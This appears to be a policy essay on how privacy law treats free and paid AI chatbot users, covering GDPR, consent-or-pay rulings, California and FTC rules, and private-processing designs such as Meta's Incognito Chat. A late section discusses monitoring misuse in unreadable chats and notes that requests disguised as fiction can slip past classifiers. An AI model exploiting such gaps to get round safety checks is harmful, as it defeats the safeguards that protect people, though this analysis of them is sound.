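The GDPR puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" only follows the controller's instructions, and OpenAI calls itself one in its commercial contracts. When a Plus subscriber pastes in her doctor's letter, OpenAI decides how long to store it and whether to train on it, so OpenAI is the controller. When a hospital's employee pastes the same letter into an Enterprise account, the hospital makes most of those decisions and OpenAI is its processor. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 24 August, therefore doesn't cover content that it handles for business customers.

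These roles depend on what a company does, whatever its contract says. If OpenAI trained its general models on a hospital's chats, it would become a controller for that use and need its own legal justification. The hospital would also have to justify handing over its patients' data. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to keep training off by default.

Price doesn't determine who the data controller is. OpenAI is the controller for both free and Pro accounts. An employee with an Enterprise account has the same rights over her personal data, but normally has to exercise them through her employer.

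### Training and the right to object

A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. One is consent, and another is "legitimate interests", which doesn't require the company to ask first. Mondaq's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report* describes how European regulators examined OpenAI's reliance on legitimate interests, in investigations that ran until February 2024. The regulators looked separately at training on users' prompts.

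*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, sets out the three-part test that a company relying on this ground must pass. The company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned, especially children, must not outweigh it. OpenAI can easily meet the first part, since building a better model is a lawful aim. Necessity is harder to show, because Anthropic built a successful assistant without training on consumers' chats unless they had opted in. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests could justify AI training in some cases but left the regulators to decide each case.

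Under the GDPR, people can object when a company relies on legitimate interests to process their data. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue, though it can ask for a reason connected to the person's situation. OpenAI doesn't ask for a reason when people turn off training in ChatGPT, so in this respect it offers more than the law requires. Companies must also act on objections free of charge, so OpenAI couldn't lawfully reserve the European opt-out for Plus subscribers while it relied on legitimate interests.

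Health data needs a further justification, such as explicit consent. A patient who pastes in a medical letter and never opens her settings hasn't clearly given that consent, so the legal case for training on chats by default looks weakest for the most sensitive chats. Removing identifying details before training would help only if nobody could reasonably work out who she was.

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had planned to train models on emails and direct messages that their AI agents could reach. The regulator told them that this would break the GDPR, and they agreed not to do it. The statement doesn't cover what people type into a chatbot themselves. But a user who pastes in a friend's email exposes the friend in much the same way, and the friend can't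 change the user's settings.

### "Consent or pay"

European law is stricter when a company relies on consent, because people must give it freely. In November 2023, Meta offered its European users the choice to accept personalised ads on Facebook and Instagram or pay a monthly subscription for no ads, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025).

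The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg regulators asked whether people who clicked "accept" in such a system had given valid consent. The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) concluded that, in most cases, users of large online platforms had not. It warned against turning data protection into "a feature that data subjects have to pay to enjoy".

The EDPB didn't ban fees. The EU's Court of Justice had said in a 2023 judgment against Meta that people who refuse tracking must get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The EDPB also advised platforms to consider a third choice, a free version without behavioural advertising, which uses profiles built by observing people over time. That version could still carry other ads, such as those based on the page someone is reading.

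Regulators assess consent against several conditions. People who refuse must not suffer a detriment, such as losing a service they depend on. The company must not exploit an imbalance of power or demand consent for data use that the service doesn't need. It must also let people consent to their data being used for one purpose but not another. OpenAI meets this last condition in part by offering separate settings for ads and training.

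Evidence from other websites suggests that a choice between paying and being tracked isn't enough. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026) cites research that found consent rates of 99% to 99.9% on European sites with payment barriers. Some of the people who consented may not mind tracking, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them would have agreed to it if refusing had been free.

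### The decision against Meta

In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). This law applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses rely on to reach customers. A gatekeeper needs consent to combine someone's data across its services, and must offer a less personalised but equivalent service to anyone who refuses. The Commission found that Meta had not given people that choice (*Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, 2025).

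*A First Take on the European Commission’s DMA Decision Against Meta* notes that the decision covers only March to November 2024. Meta then added a free option with "less personalized ads", which the Commission didn't rule on. In July 2025, Meta asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and *Meta's €200M DMA fine over 'pay or consent'* lists the case as under appeal. In December 2025, Meta agreed to give users a clearer choice between fully personalised ads and ads based on less data from January 2026.

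Meta's experience shows that a free option with less tracking is commercially possible, at least for a company of its size. The DMA's introductory text allows that option to be lower quality only where this follows directly from the company not having the data. For instance, a social network with less data might show less relevant posts, but it couldn't use a user's refusal to be tracked as a reason to limit their photo uploads.

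### Does the reasoning reach ChatGPT?

The DMA doesn't yet bind ChatGPT, because the European Commission has not named OpenAI a gatekeeper. On 31 August 2026, however, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under another law, the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing risks to minors, fundamental rights and users' mental health.

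Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think gatekeeper status for OpenAI "no longer looks far-fetched", since the DMA also covers search engines. OpenAI would first have to meet separate and heavier tests. Under its new DSA duties, it will have to publish a register of its ads and account for its advertising system in its risk assessment. The register should help outsiders see which companies advertise in ChatGPT, though the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function and may not cover every chat.

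The EDPB's opinion applies more broadly than the DMA because it defines a large online platform loosely, by features such as the number of users and the scale of processing. ChatGPT's search function alone had 159.1 million users in the EU, so a regulator could easily apply the opinion to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's European system looks much better under that opinion than Meta's original one. A Free or Go user who refuses to let OpenAI use her old chats for ads still gets the full service, with generic ads based on her current chat. PPC Land doubts that the free version without ads is a genuine equivalent, because it has lower limits. That may not matter, since the version with generic ads is already a free alternative without long-term profiling.

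ChatGPT users can also leave more easily than Facebook users, who may lose touch with friends if they go. Someone who leaves ChatGPT can ask Claude the same question, though she may lose years of saved chats and memories. The EDPB takes that kind of loss into account when a service adds "consent or pay" after people have come to depend on it.

The generic ads may be the weakest part of OpenAI's position. OpenAI relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for showing them, so it doesn't ask for consent. Regulators usually regard contextual ads as less intrusive, but the context in a chat is what one person has just typed, not a web article that thousands of people read. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's policy gives only the company's own view of its legal basis, which no regulator had endorsed by August.

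### California's equal-treatment rule

California's main privacy law lets people see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them. They can also stop a company from selling their data or sharing it for ads based on their activity across different companies' services. The company generally may not charge people more or give them worse service for using any of these rights, unless the difference is "reasonably related" to the value of their data to the business.

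California's regulations give the example of a music service with a free version and a premium version at $5 a month. If only premium customers can stop the sale of their data, the company is discriminating unless the $5 is reasonably related to the data's value. A company that can't estimate that value in good faith may not offer such a difference in price or service. The state therefore allows companies to sell privacy, but only for roughly what the data is worth.

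The equal-treatment rule has large gaps for chatbots. The rights it protects don't include a general right to stop a company from training its own models on a customer's chats, or from using those chats to choose ads inside its own product. If OpenAI began charging Californians for the training opt-out, the rule probably wouldn't stop it.

The rule also protects people who have used a right, but it has little effect on defaults. In May 2026, The Keyword reported that OpenAI had switched on marketing cookies by default for free users in the United States, while exempting Plus and Enterprise subscribers. These cookies help OpenAI target its own promotions on other companies' sites. The practice seems to pass the music-service test because free users can switch the cookies off at no charge, though they have to act to get a protection that Plus subscribers get by default.

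OpenAI's US policy now mentions a right "to be free from retaliation" for using privacy rights, according to Somantix Ledger's *OpenAI Adds a Rights List, Pinned Directly to the Ad Disclosure*. Regulators could treat breaking that promise as deception, even in a state with no equal-treatment rule.

### Quiet changes to the terms

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive practices, but it has no general power to require the same privacy terms for free and paid users. In February 2024, its staff warned AI companies that they could break the law if they began training on customers' data and disclosed this only through a quiet, retroactive change to their terms.

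The warning drew on older cases and did not create a new rule. In 2004, the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' details, then rewrote its policy and rented out details it had already collected. In 2021, the agency made Everalbum, a photo app that had allegedly misled its users, delete models it had trained on their photos. A company that breaks its promises about training could therefore have to delete the resulting model.

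Anthropic's 2025 change to its training default doesn't fit the warning well, because the company showed every existing user a notice and excluded old chats from training unless the user resumed them.

OpenAI's launch of ads raises a harder problem, because the company could match ads to chats that Americans wrote before ChatGPT had any. OpenAI announced this publicly and let users turn it off. No court appears to have decided whether that notice and opt-out are enough, which is the kind of question the FTC's warning raises.

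### Why a hospital's account has more protection

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, covers doctors, hospitals, health insurers and the companies that handle records for them. A hospital's agreement with OpenAI binds OpenAI to HIPAA's rules, but a patient who downloads her own record and pastes it into ChatGPT has no such agreement and can't get one by paying for Pro. HIPAA usually stops applying to her copy once she takes it out of the health system, though it would still apply if she used a chatbot that the hospital offers through its patient website.

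Other laws fill part of the gap. The FTC can penalise a health app that discloses people's data without permission, and some apps must notify users of a breach. Washington State requires companies to get consent before collecting health data they don't need to provide the service a customer asked for. That could make training AI on a Seattle patient's symptoms by default legally risky, though a company might argue that it removes the health information first.

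Europe has less of this problem because the GDPR's extra protection applies to sensitive data regardless of who holds it. A diagnosis counts as sensitive whether it is in a hospital's system or a free chatbot account.

### Cases against chatbot companies

In the best-known privacy case, Italy's regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT in the country in 2023. The service returned about a month later. In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported the regulator's finding that OpenAI had trained on people's data "without having an adequate legal basis". The Garante also objected to OpenAI's privacy notices, its lack of age checks and its failure to report a data breach. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and appealed.

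The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on which country's regulator had the power to act. Under the GDPR, the regulator where a company has its main European base normally leads cross-border cases. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as its main European base in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish earlier violations, but the court held that it should have sent the whole case to Ireland.

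OpenAI therefore won without showing that its training was lawful. The Irish regulator could take up the allegations, but much of its work with AI companies consists of voluntary talks before a product launch. These talks can stop a bad practice early, as its December statement shows, but they produce few public rulings that users or competitors could rely on. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* notes that the regulator made Meta and LinkedIn improve transparency and protect under-18s when training on Europeans' data, but had not approved the training.

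American states have concentrated on safety. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. The central claim is about what OpenAI told the public, so it doesn't depend on whether a user paid.

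The first American laws on companion chatbots don't distinguish free from paid users either. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, so a company couldn't sell suicide safeguards as a premium feature in either state. Companies must also make clear that the user isn't talking to a person. California exempts bots that serve only certain purposes, such as customer service or a business's internal operations, so some workplace tools may be exempt whether or not users pay for them.

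### A free user refuses ads and gets fewer messages

Suppose two free users, one in Dublin and one in Los Angeles, choose ChatGPT's Ads-Free option, which allows fewer messages and no image generation.

The Dublin user could have refused personalised ads, accepted generic ones and kept her full allowance. OpenAI will argue that she lost messages because she refused advertising altogether, and that data protection law gives her control over her data, not a right to a free service without ads. The EDPB accepts that platforms don't always have to offer their services for free.

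Her best reply is that the generic ads used her data too, because OpenAI chose them from what she typed. Under the GDPR, anyone can stop a company from using their data for direct marketing, without giving a reason. If choosing ads from a live chat counts as direct marketing, OpenAI must stop when she objects, and taking away her messages looks like a penalty for using a right. In Britain, which has a similar rule, Tanya O'Carroll made this kind of claim about Facebook's targeted ads, but Meta settled in March 2025 before a court could decide.

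OpenAI could avoid the dispute by adding ads that aren't based on the conversation. If it showed the same tent ad to everyone in Ireland, the user could keep her full allowance and OpenAI would keep some of the revenue.

The Los Angeles user has a weaker case. Choosing not to see ads isn't one of the rights in California's law, so the equal-treatment rule probably doesn't apply. The rule would apply if OpenAI gave her fewer messages because she had stopped the company from sharing her identifiers with marketing partners for ads on other sites. OpenAI would then have to show that the reduction was reasonably related to the value of her data.

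With invented figures, suppose sharing her identifiers earns OpenAI 30 cents a month, and each message costs it 0.2 cents to answer:

30 ÷ 0.2 = 150 messages a month

OpenAI might be able to defend a cut of about 150 messages, but not a cut of 1,500. She would probably prefer to measure her loss by the cost of buying the messages back, which could be far more than 30 cents. The regulations list several ways to value the data but no way to price a lost message.

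| What OpenAI might do | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Cut messages if she refuses ads based on past chats | Probably unlawful, because her consent wouldn't be free | Probably lawful if OpenAI uses the chats only for its own ads |
| Cut messages if she refuses all ads | Unclear, and depends on whether generic ads are direct marketing | Probably lawful |
| Cut messages if she stops data sharing for ads on other sites | Probably unlawful | Lawful only if the cut matches the value of the data |
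| Charge her to opt out of training | Unlawful if she has a valid right to object | Probably not covered by the equal-treatment rule |

No court appears to have ruled on a chatbot in any of these four situations. The Dublin user could complain to the Irish regulator or sue. The Los Angeles user can't sue under the equal-treatment rule and would have to persuade California's privacy agency or attorney general to act.

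## Which protections should not depend on price?

Everyone should get the protections that prevent serious harm and cost little to extend, such as suicide safeguards, secure logins and a rule that companies train only on conversations people have agreed to share. Companies can reasonably charge for stronger models, administrator tools and an ad-free service. The hardest case is private processing, which stops even the provider from reading a chat. It now looks cheap enough to offer everyone for sensitive conversations, but it removes much of the monitoring that providers use to catch dangerous users.

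### The argument for a common minimum

The argument has four premises:

1. Some protections prevent serious harm.
2. Individuals can't judge these protections or bargain for them.
3. Most people keep the default, so the default decides who gets the protection.
4. Providers can afford to extend the protection to everyone.

If all four are true of a protection, a company shouldn't reserve it for people who pay or sign a business contract.

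Suicide safeguards clearly prevent serious harm. The case for keeping chats out of training is weaker because there is little evidence that training on people's conversations has harmed them, though a leaked diagnosis can't be taken back. Privacy can also protect people who want to hurt others. Anonymous free accounts are harder to police, as Zoom found, so a provider may need to watch them more closely than a bank's accounts. This is a good reason not to give anonymous users zero data retention (ZDR), but it doesn't justify using their chats to train a general model or choose ads. Christakis recommends separate controls for safety, analytics and training, so that a company can't use the need for one to justify the others.

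Few people can judge what they are agreeing to. King and colleagues cite an estimate that reading the privacy policies people encounter would take hundreds of hours. The studies of awareness also found that many users know little about the risks or the available settings. Organisations accept duties in return for better terms, such as answering for their users' conduct and investigating alerts. Those duties can justify offering them ZDR or models with fewer safeguards, but they don't explain the training default, which two friends can get by buying Business seats without employing a security officer.

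Defaults also seem to conflict with what many people want. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of over 2,000 American adults, which Christakis cites in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information. The best defence of the current default is that conversations improve the model for everyone, including people who refuse to share theirs. But businesses already benefit without contributing. A provider could test how much the default matters by training two versions of a model, one only on volunteers' chats and one on everyone's. If the volunteer version gave clearly worse medical answers in Hindi, for example, the case for the current default would be much stronger.

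Free services already lose money, which is the main reason to doubt that companies can afford to add protections to them. OpenAI lost close to $8 billion in 2025, when only about 5% of its roughly 800 million weekly users paid, according to Christakis. That is about $10 per weekly user, although the loss also includes the cost of developing new models. A protection that cost several dollars per person could lead OpenAI to shrink the Free tier. These losses are a good argument for allowing ads, but they are a weak argument against protections that only require changing a setting, which costs almost nothing.

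### Four proposals

| Proposal | What it would protect | What it would cost the provider | What people would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only with consent | Chats of people who never open their settings | Training data of unknown value | Possibly some improvement in later models |
| Separating chat history from training | People who want saved chats without training | Little, apart from some training data | Some privacy, if they keep more old chats |
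| Opt-outs that feedback can't override | Chats that users rate | Context for some bad answers | An extra click when they want to share a chat |
| Sealed Mode | Health and other sensitive chats | New infrastructure and less monitoring | Some features and speed |

Asking for consent before training would help the most people. It would also change the default for teenagers with linked accounts. It wouldn't protect the accountant's client, because the accountant would be the one giving consent.

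Christakis recommends separating history from training. This would mainly affect Google, which ties saved chats to the training choice, and Anthropic, which ties storage periods to it. ChatGPT already separates the two, so the change is practical at a very large scale. But a Gemini user who now avoids training by letting her chats be deleted after 72 hours might start keeping years of them, which a thief or a court could obtain. Google should therefore keep its automatic deletion for people who choose history without training.

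Providers could easily solve the feedback problem by having a thumbs-down send only the rating unless the user ticks a box to include the conversation. They would lose useful detail about some mistakes, including dangerous ones, but a patient who received the wrong dose could still choose to share the whole chat.

Sealed Mode is the most ambitious proposal. Christakis suggests a separate entrance in the app, perhaps labelled "Health & Wellbeing", where the stricter rules would apply from the first message. With the user's permission, the assistant could remember their conditions, medicines and allergies, but only inside that part of the app. This is an advantage over a temporary chat, which forgets everything, including allergies.

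To prevent people from using Sealed Mode to hide crimes, the assistant would refuse or redirect questions unrelated to health. Automated checks would still look for imminent self-harm and certain kinds of abuse, and a person could read a chat only in exceptional cases that the provider had defined in advance. The topic limit would sometimes exclude people who badly need the protection. For example, a woman who asks how to hide money from a violent husband has a safety problem, a legal problem and possibly a health problem, but she would lose the protection if the assistant sent her back to the ordinary chat.

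Christakis leaves open who would check that providers keep the promise. Providers could vouch for themselves, follow a technical standard or seek certification from a regulator. Self-declaration would be quickest, but it would leave users with another promise they can't verify. He also accepts that the design might be slower or more expensive, and might give worse answers in some settings.

### How private processing works

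Private processing replaces some of that trust with technical limits. Meta uses it for Incognito Chat, a way to talk to Meta AI that it announced on 13 May 2026 for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, call it the first real-world version of Sealed Mode. If a patient pastes in her doctor's letter, the system should work like this:

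1. Her phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay knows who she is but can't read her request, while Meta receives the request without her identity.
2. A chip in Meta's server sends her phone a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
3. Her phone compares this with the fingerprint of the version that Meta has published and outside auditors have reviewed. If they don't match, the phone sends nothing more.
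4. The phone encrypts the letter with a temporary key that it shares only with an isolated part of the server.
5. Software inside that isolated area decrypts the letter, checks it for harmful content and runs the model.
6. The server encrypts the answer, sends it back and erases the letter from its memory.

Meta's staff and ordinary systems never have access to the readable text. A court couldn't obtain the chat from Meta afterwards, because Meta would have no copy. A temporary ChatGPT chat offers neither protection, because OpenAI receives and stores the readable text.

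The fingerprint check protects users only if it is implemented correctly. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit of the underlying system that found 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one case, the server loaded some settings after the chip had taken the fingerprint. A dishonest Meta employee could have used those settings to add software that copied every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the server as genuine.

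Another flaw meant that someone who broke into the isolated area once could have set up a fake server and kept showing phones the stolen fingerprint as proof. Meta fixed this by tying each proof to a single connection. It fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four, leaving eight minor ones. The audit is good evidence that outside checks are worthwhile and that a company could easily make similar mistakes without them.

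This kind of isolation defends against malicious software, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that it isn't designed to withstand someone who can physically tamper with the machine. The company that users most want to keep out often owns the building where the machine is kept. dkg, in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, argues that the technology is therefore a weak defence against an operator as powerful as Meta. It would still make spying much harder than opening a database, and an employee would probably need help from several colleagues.

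A model that runs entirely on the user's phone avoids the problem, and *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) describes this approach as less concerning. But phones can't run the largest models. A server can also compute an answer without decrypting the question. Belfort has a research preview that does this with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but warns people not to enter real sensitive data.

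### What private processing costs

Isolated hardware adds surprisingly little to the computing bill. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites a test in which it reduced the performance of Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%. A provider would then need up to 7.5% more chips to do the same work:

1 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 1.075

If a sealed health mode handled 21% of conversations, the share in which Zaman and Hoque found health information, the provider would need about 1.6% more computing capacity overall. This estimate excludes engineering, audits and any training data the provider lost, and the figure may differ for the largest models. But hardware costs alone don't seem to justify restricting private processing to expensive plans.

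OpenAI and Anthropic had not documented any such processing for their models as of September 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). The paper estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years by adapting existing systems. Biderman, Narayan and Ré proposed a similar design for chatbots in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), so the basic idea isn't specific to WhatsApp.

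### Private systems people can already use

Apple has used private processing since 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, it has since extended the system to Google's data centres. Apple keeps a public-style record of all the Google hardware involved, and nobody can secretly rewrite that record. For the most sensitive parts, it relies on security checks from at least two independent suppliers. It also promises to publish the software and let researchers examine working servers. When Apple announced the expansion in June 2026, it was still phasing in the full protections.

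Google's version gives outsiders less to check. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a phone accepts a server that holds a secret key, which Google issues after an internal check. Google published fingerprints of the software but had not yet let outside experts inspect the evidence from those checks, though it planned to. NCC Group, a security firm Google hired, also found that the timing of traffic through the relay could reveal users' identities under certain conditions (The Hacker News, 2025). Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once.

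Both systems come with a device, so access still depends on what someone can afford. According to Google's announcement, *Private AI Compute* supports particular features on Pixel phones, such as summaries in the Recorder app. A medical question typed into the ordinary Gemini app is subject to Gemini's usual storage and review rules.

Confer, a chatbot from Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, encrypts conversations with a key on the user's device, and people with enough technical knowledge can check the server's code, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. IBTimes UK's *Go Ahead, Tell It Everything* reports that free users get 20 messages a day and five active chats, while unlimited use and advanced models cost about $35 a month. Confer therefore charges for more use and better models but gives free users the same basic privacy, which is how a common minimum should work.

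Proton's assistant, Lumo, protects saved chats so that only the user's device can read them. In *Lumo*, Proton also promises not to log live conversations, but this protection seems to depend more on trusting the company. The browser maker Brave added encrypted chats with one open-weight model to its Leo assistant in October 2026, according to a forum copy of its announcement, *Brave Browser AI Leo Gets End-to-end Encrypted Chat*.

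| System | What it protects | Who can use it | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Demanding Apple Intelligence requests | Owners of supported Apple devices | Users depend on Apple to approve the software |
| Google Private AI Compute | Certain Pixel features | Owners of supported Pixel phones | Outside checks were incomplete in November 2025 |
| Meta Incognito Chat | Text chats with Meta AI | WhatsApp and Meta AI users, as it rolls out | No images and no memory between chats |
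| Confer | Chats | Anyone, within the free limits | A small free allowance |
| Proton Lumo | Saved chats | People with or without technical skills | No-logging promise for live chats |
| Brave Leo | Chats with one model | Brave users | Other models lack this protection |

### Catching misuse in chats nobody can read

A provider can still refuse dangerous requests without reading them. Meta runs safety classifiers inside the isolated area, and the model is trained to refuse requests such as bomb-making instructions. Christakis and Swire add that the system can temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get around the safeguards. A user who reports an answer chooses to send that exchange to Meta.

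These checks will miss some of the same things they miss elsewhere, such as a real plan presented as fiction, but here no employee can notice the mistake later. Google's system can limit how many requests someone makes by giving her phone anonymous tokens, but that doesn't reveal what she is planning. Apple doesn't explain in its announcement how it handles misuse. Its system and Google's mostly support built-in phone features, which probably give an attacker less freedom than a general chatbot. Confer's daily limit should slow down a free user who wants to run a large scam, though not one who needs a single dangerous answer.

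Private processing also prevents a provider from warning the police about a threat that appears only in a chat. OpenAI faces lawsuits over deaths in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, before which it gave the police no such warning. Christakis and Swire note that these lawsuits depend on what the company knew or should have known. A company that can't read its users' chats may be harder to sue, which gives it a selfish reason to offer privacy. Christakis and Swire argue that courts and regulators would then have to look more closely at how the company designed its classifiers.

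The fingerprint check could help with this. If a provider let outside testers attack an exact copy of the system, the fingerprint could show that users were getting the same version. Testers could measure how often the system missed suicidal messages or requests for weapons, without reading anyone's private chats. Providers should have to publish those results if they want to offer a general-purpose private chatbot widely.

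### Could individuals hold their own monitoring records?

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are for organisations, and let them keep the records that automated systems search for misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's system doesn't cover the Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans.

Storage is the easier part to adapt. Individuals don't usually rent storage from Amazon, but OpenAI said in August that it was developing a version for businesses in which OpenAI stores the content and the customer controls the key. A consumer version could keep the key on the user's phone. Users would need a safe backup, because they could otherwise lose their chats if they lost their phone.

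The alerts are a bigger problem because someone with a personal account would be investigating himself, whereas a bank has a security team to investigate its employees. A fraudster could use an alert to learn what the system can detect, and could delete his records unless the provider made him keep them for a fixed period.

Some alerts would still be useful to individuals. If someone in another country used a stolen password to search a woman's old chats for bank details, she would know at once from an alert that it wasn't her. She could also tell whether her AI agent had ignored an instruction to stop. The provider should send these alerts directly to the user, with a simple way to lock the account.

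When a chat shows signs of serious misuse, the provider could receive only the alert's type and severity, as OpenAI does with businesses, and an independent reviewer could handle appeals. If a patient's questions about a virus triggered an alert, she could then show her chat to a reviewer with a duty of confidentiality instead of to OpenAI.

Whether this would be affordable depends mostly on false alarms. Suppose the system flagged 1 in 100,000 of a billion users each month, every one of them appealed, and each appeal took 15 minutes:

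10,000 appeals × 0.25 hours = 2,500 hours a month

About 16 full-time reviewers could do that. If the system flagged 1 user in 1,000, close to the rate in the earlier example of ten suspicious requests, the reviews would take about 1,600 people.

Misuse that involves several accounts would remain difficult to detect. Anthropic says that the most sophisticated attacks can be spread across accounts, so its systems need to compare them. A relay that hides who sent each request makes that comparison much harder. A provider could give each user a permanent code name that only the isolated software can see, but someone with ten free accounts would have ten code names. A phone check like Zoom's would limit this but make users somewhat less anonymous, so a provider could require it for long private conversations while leaving a small daily allowance open to everyone.
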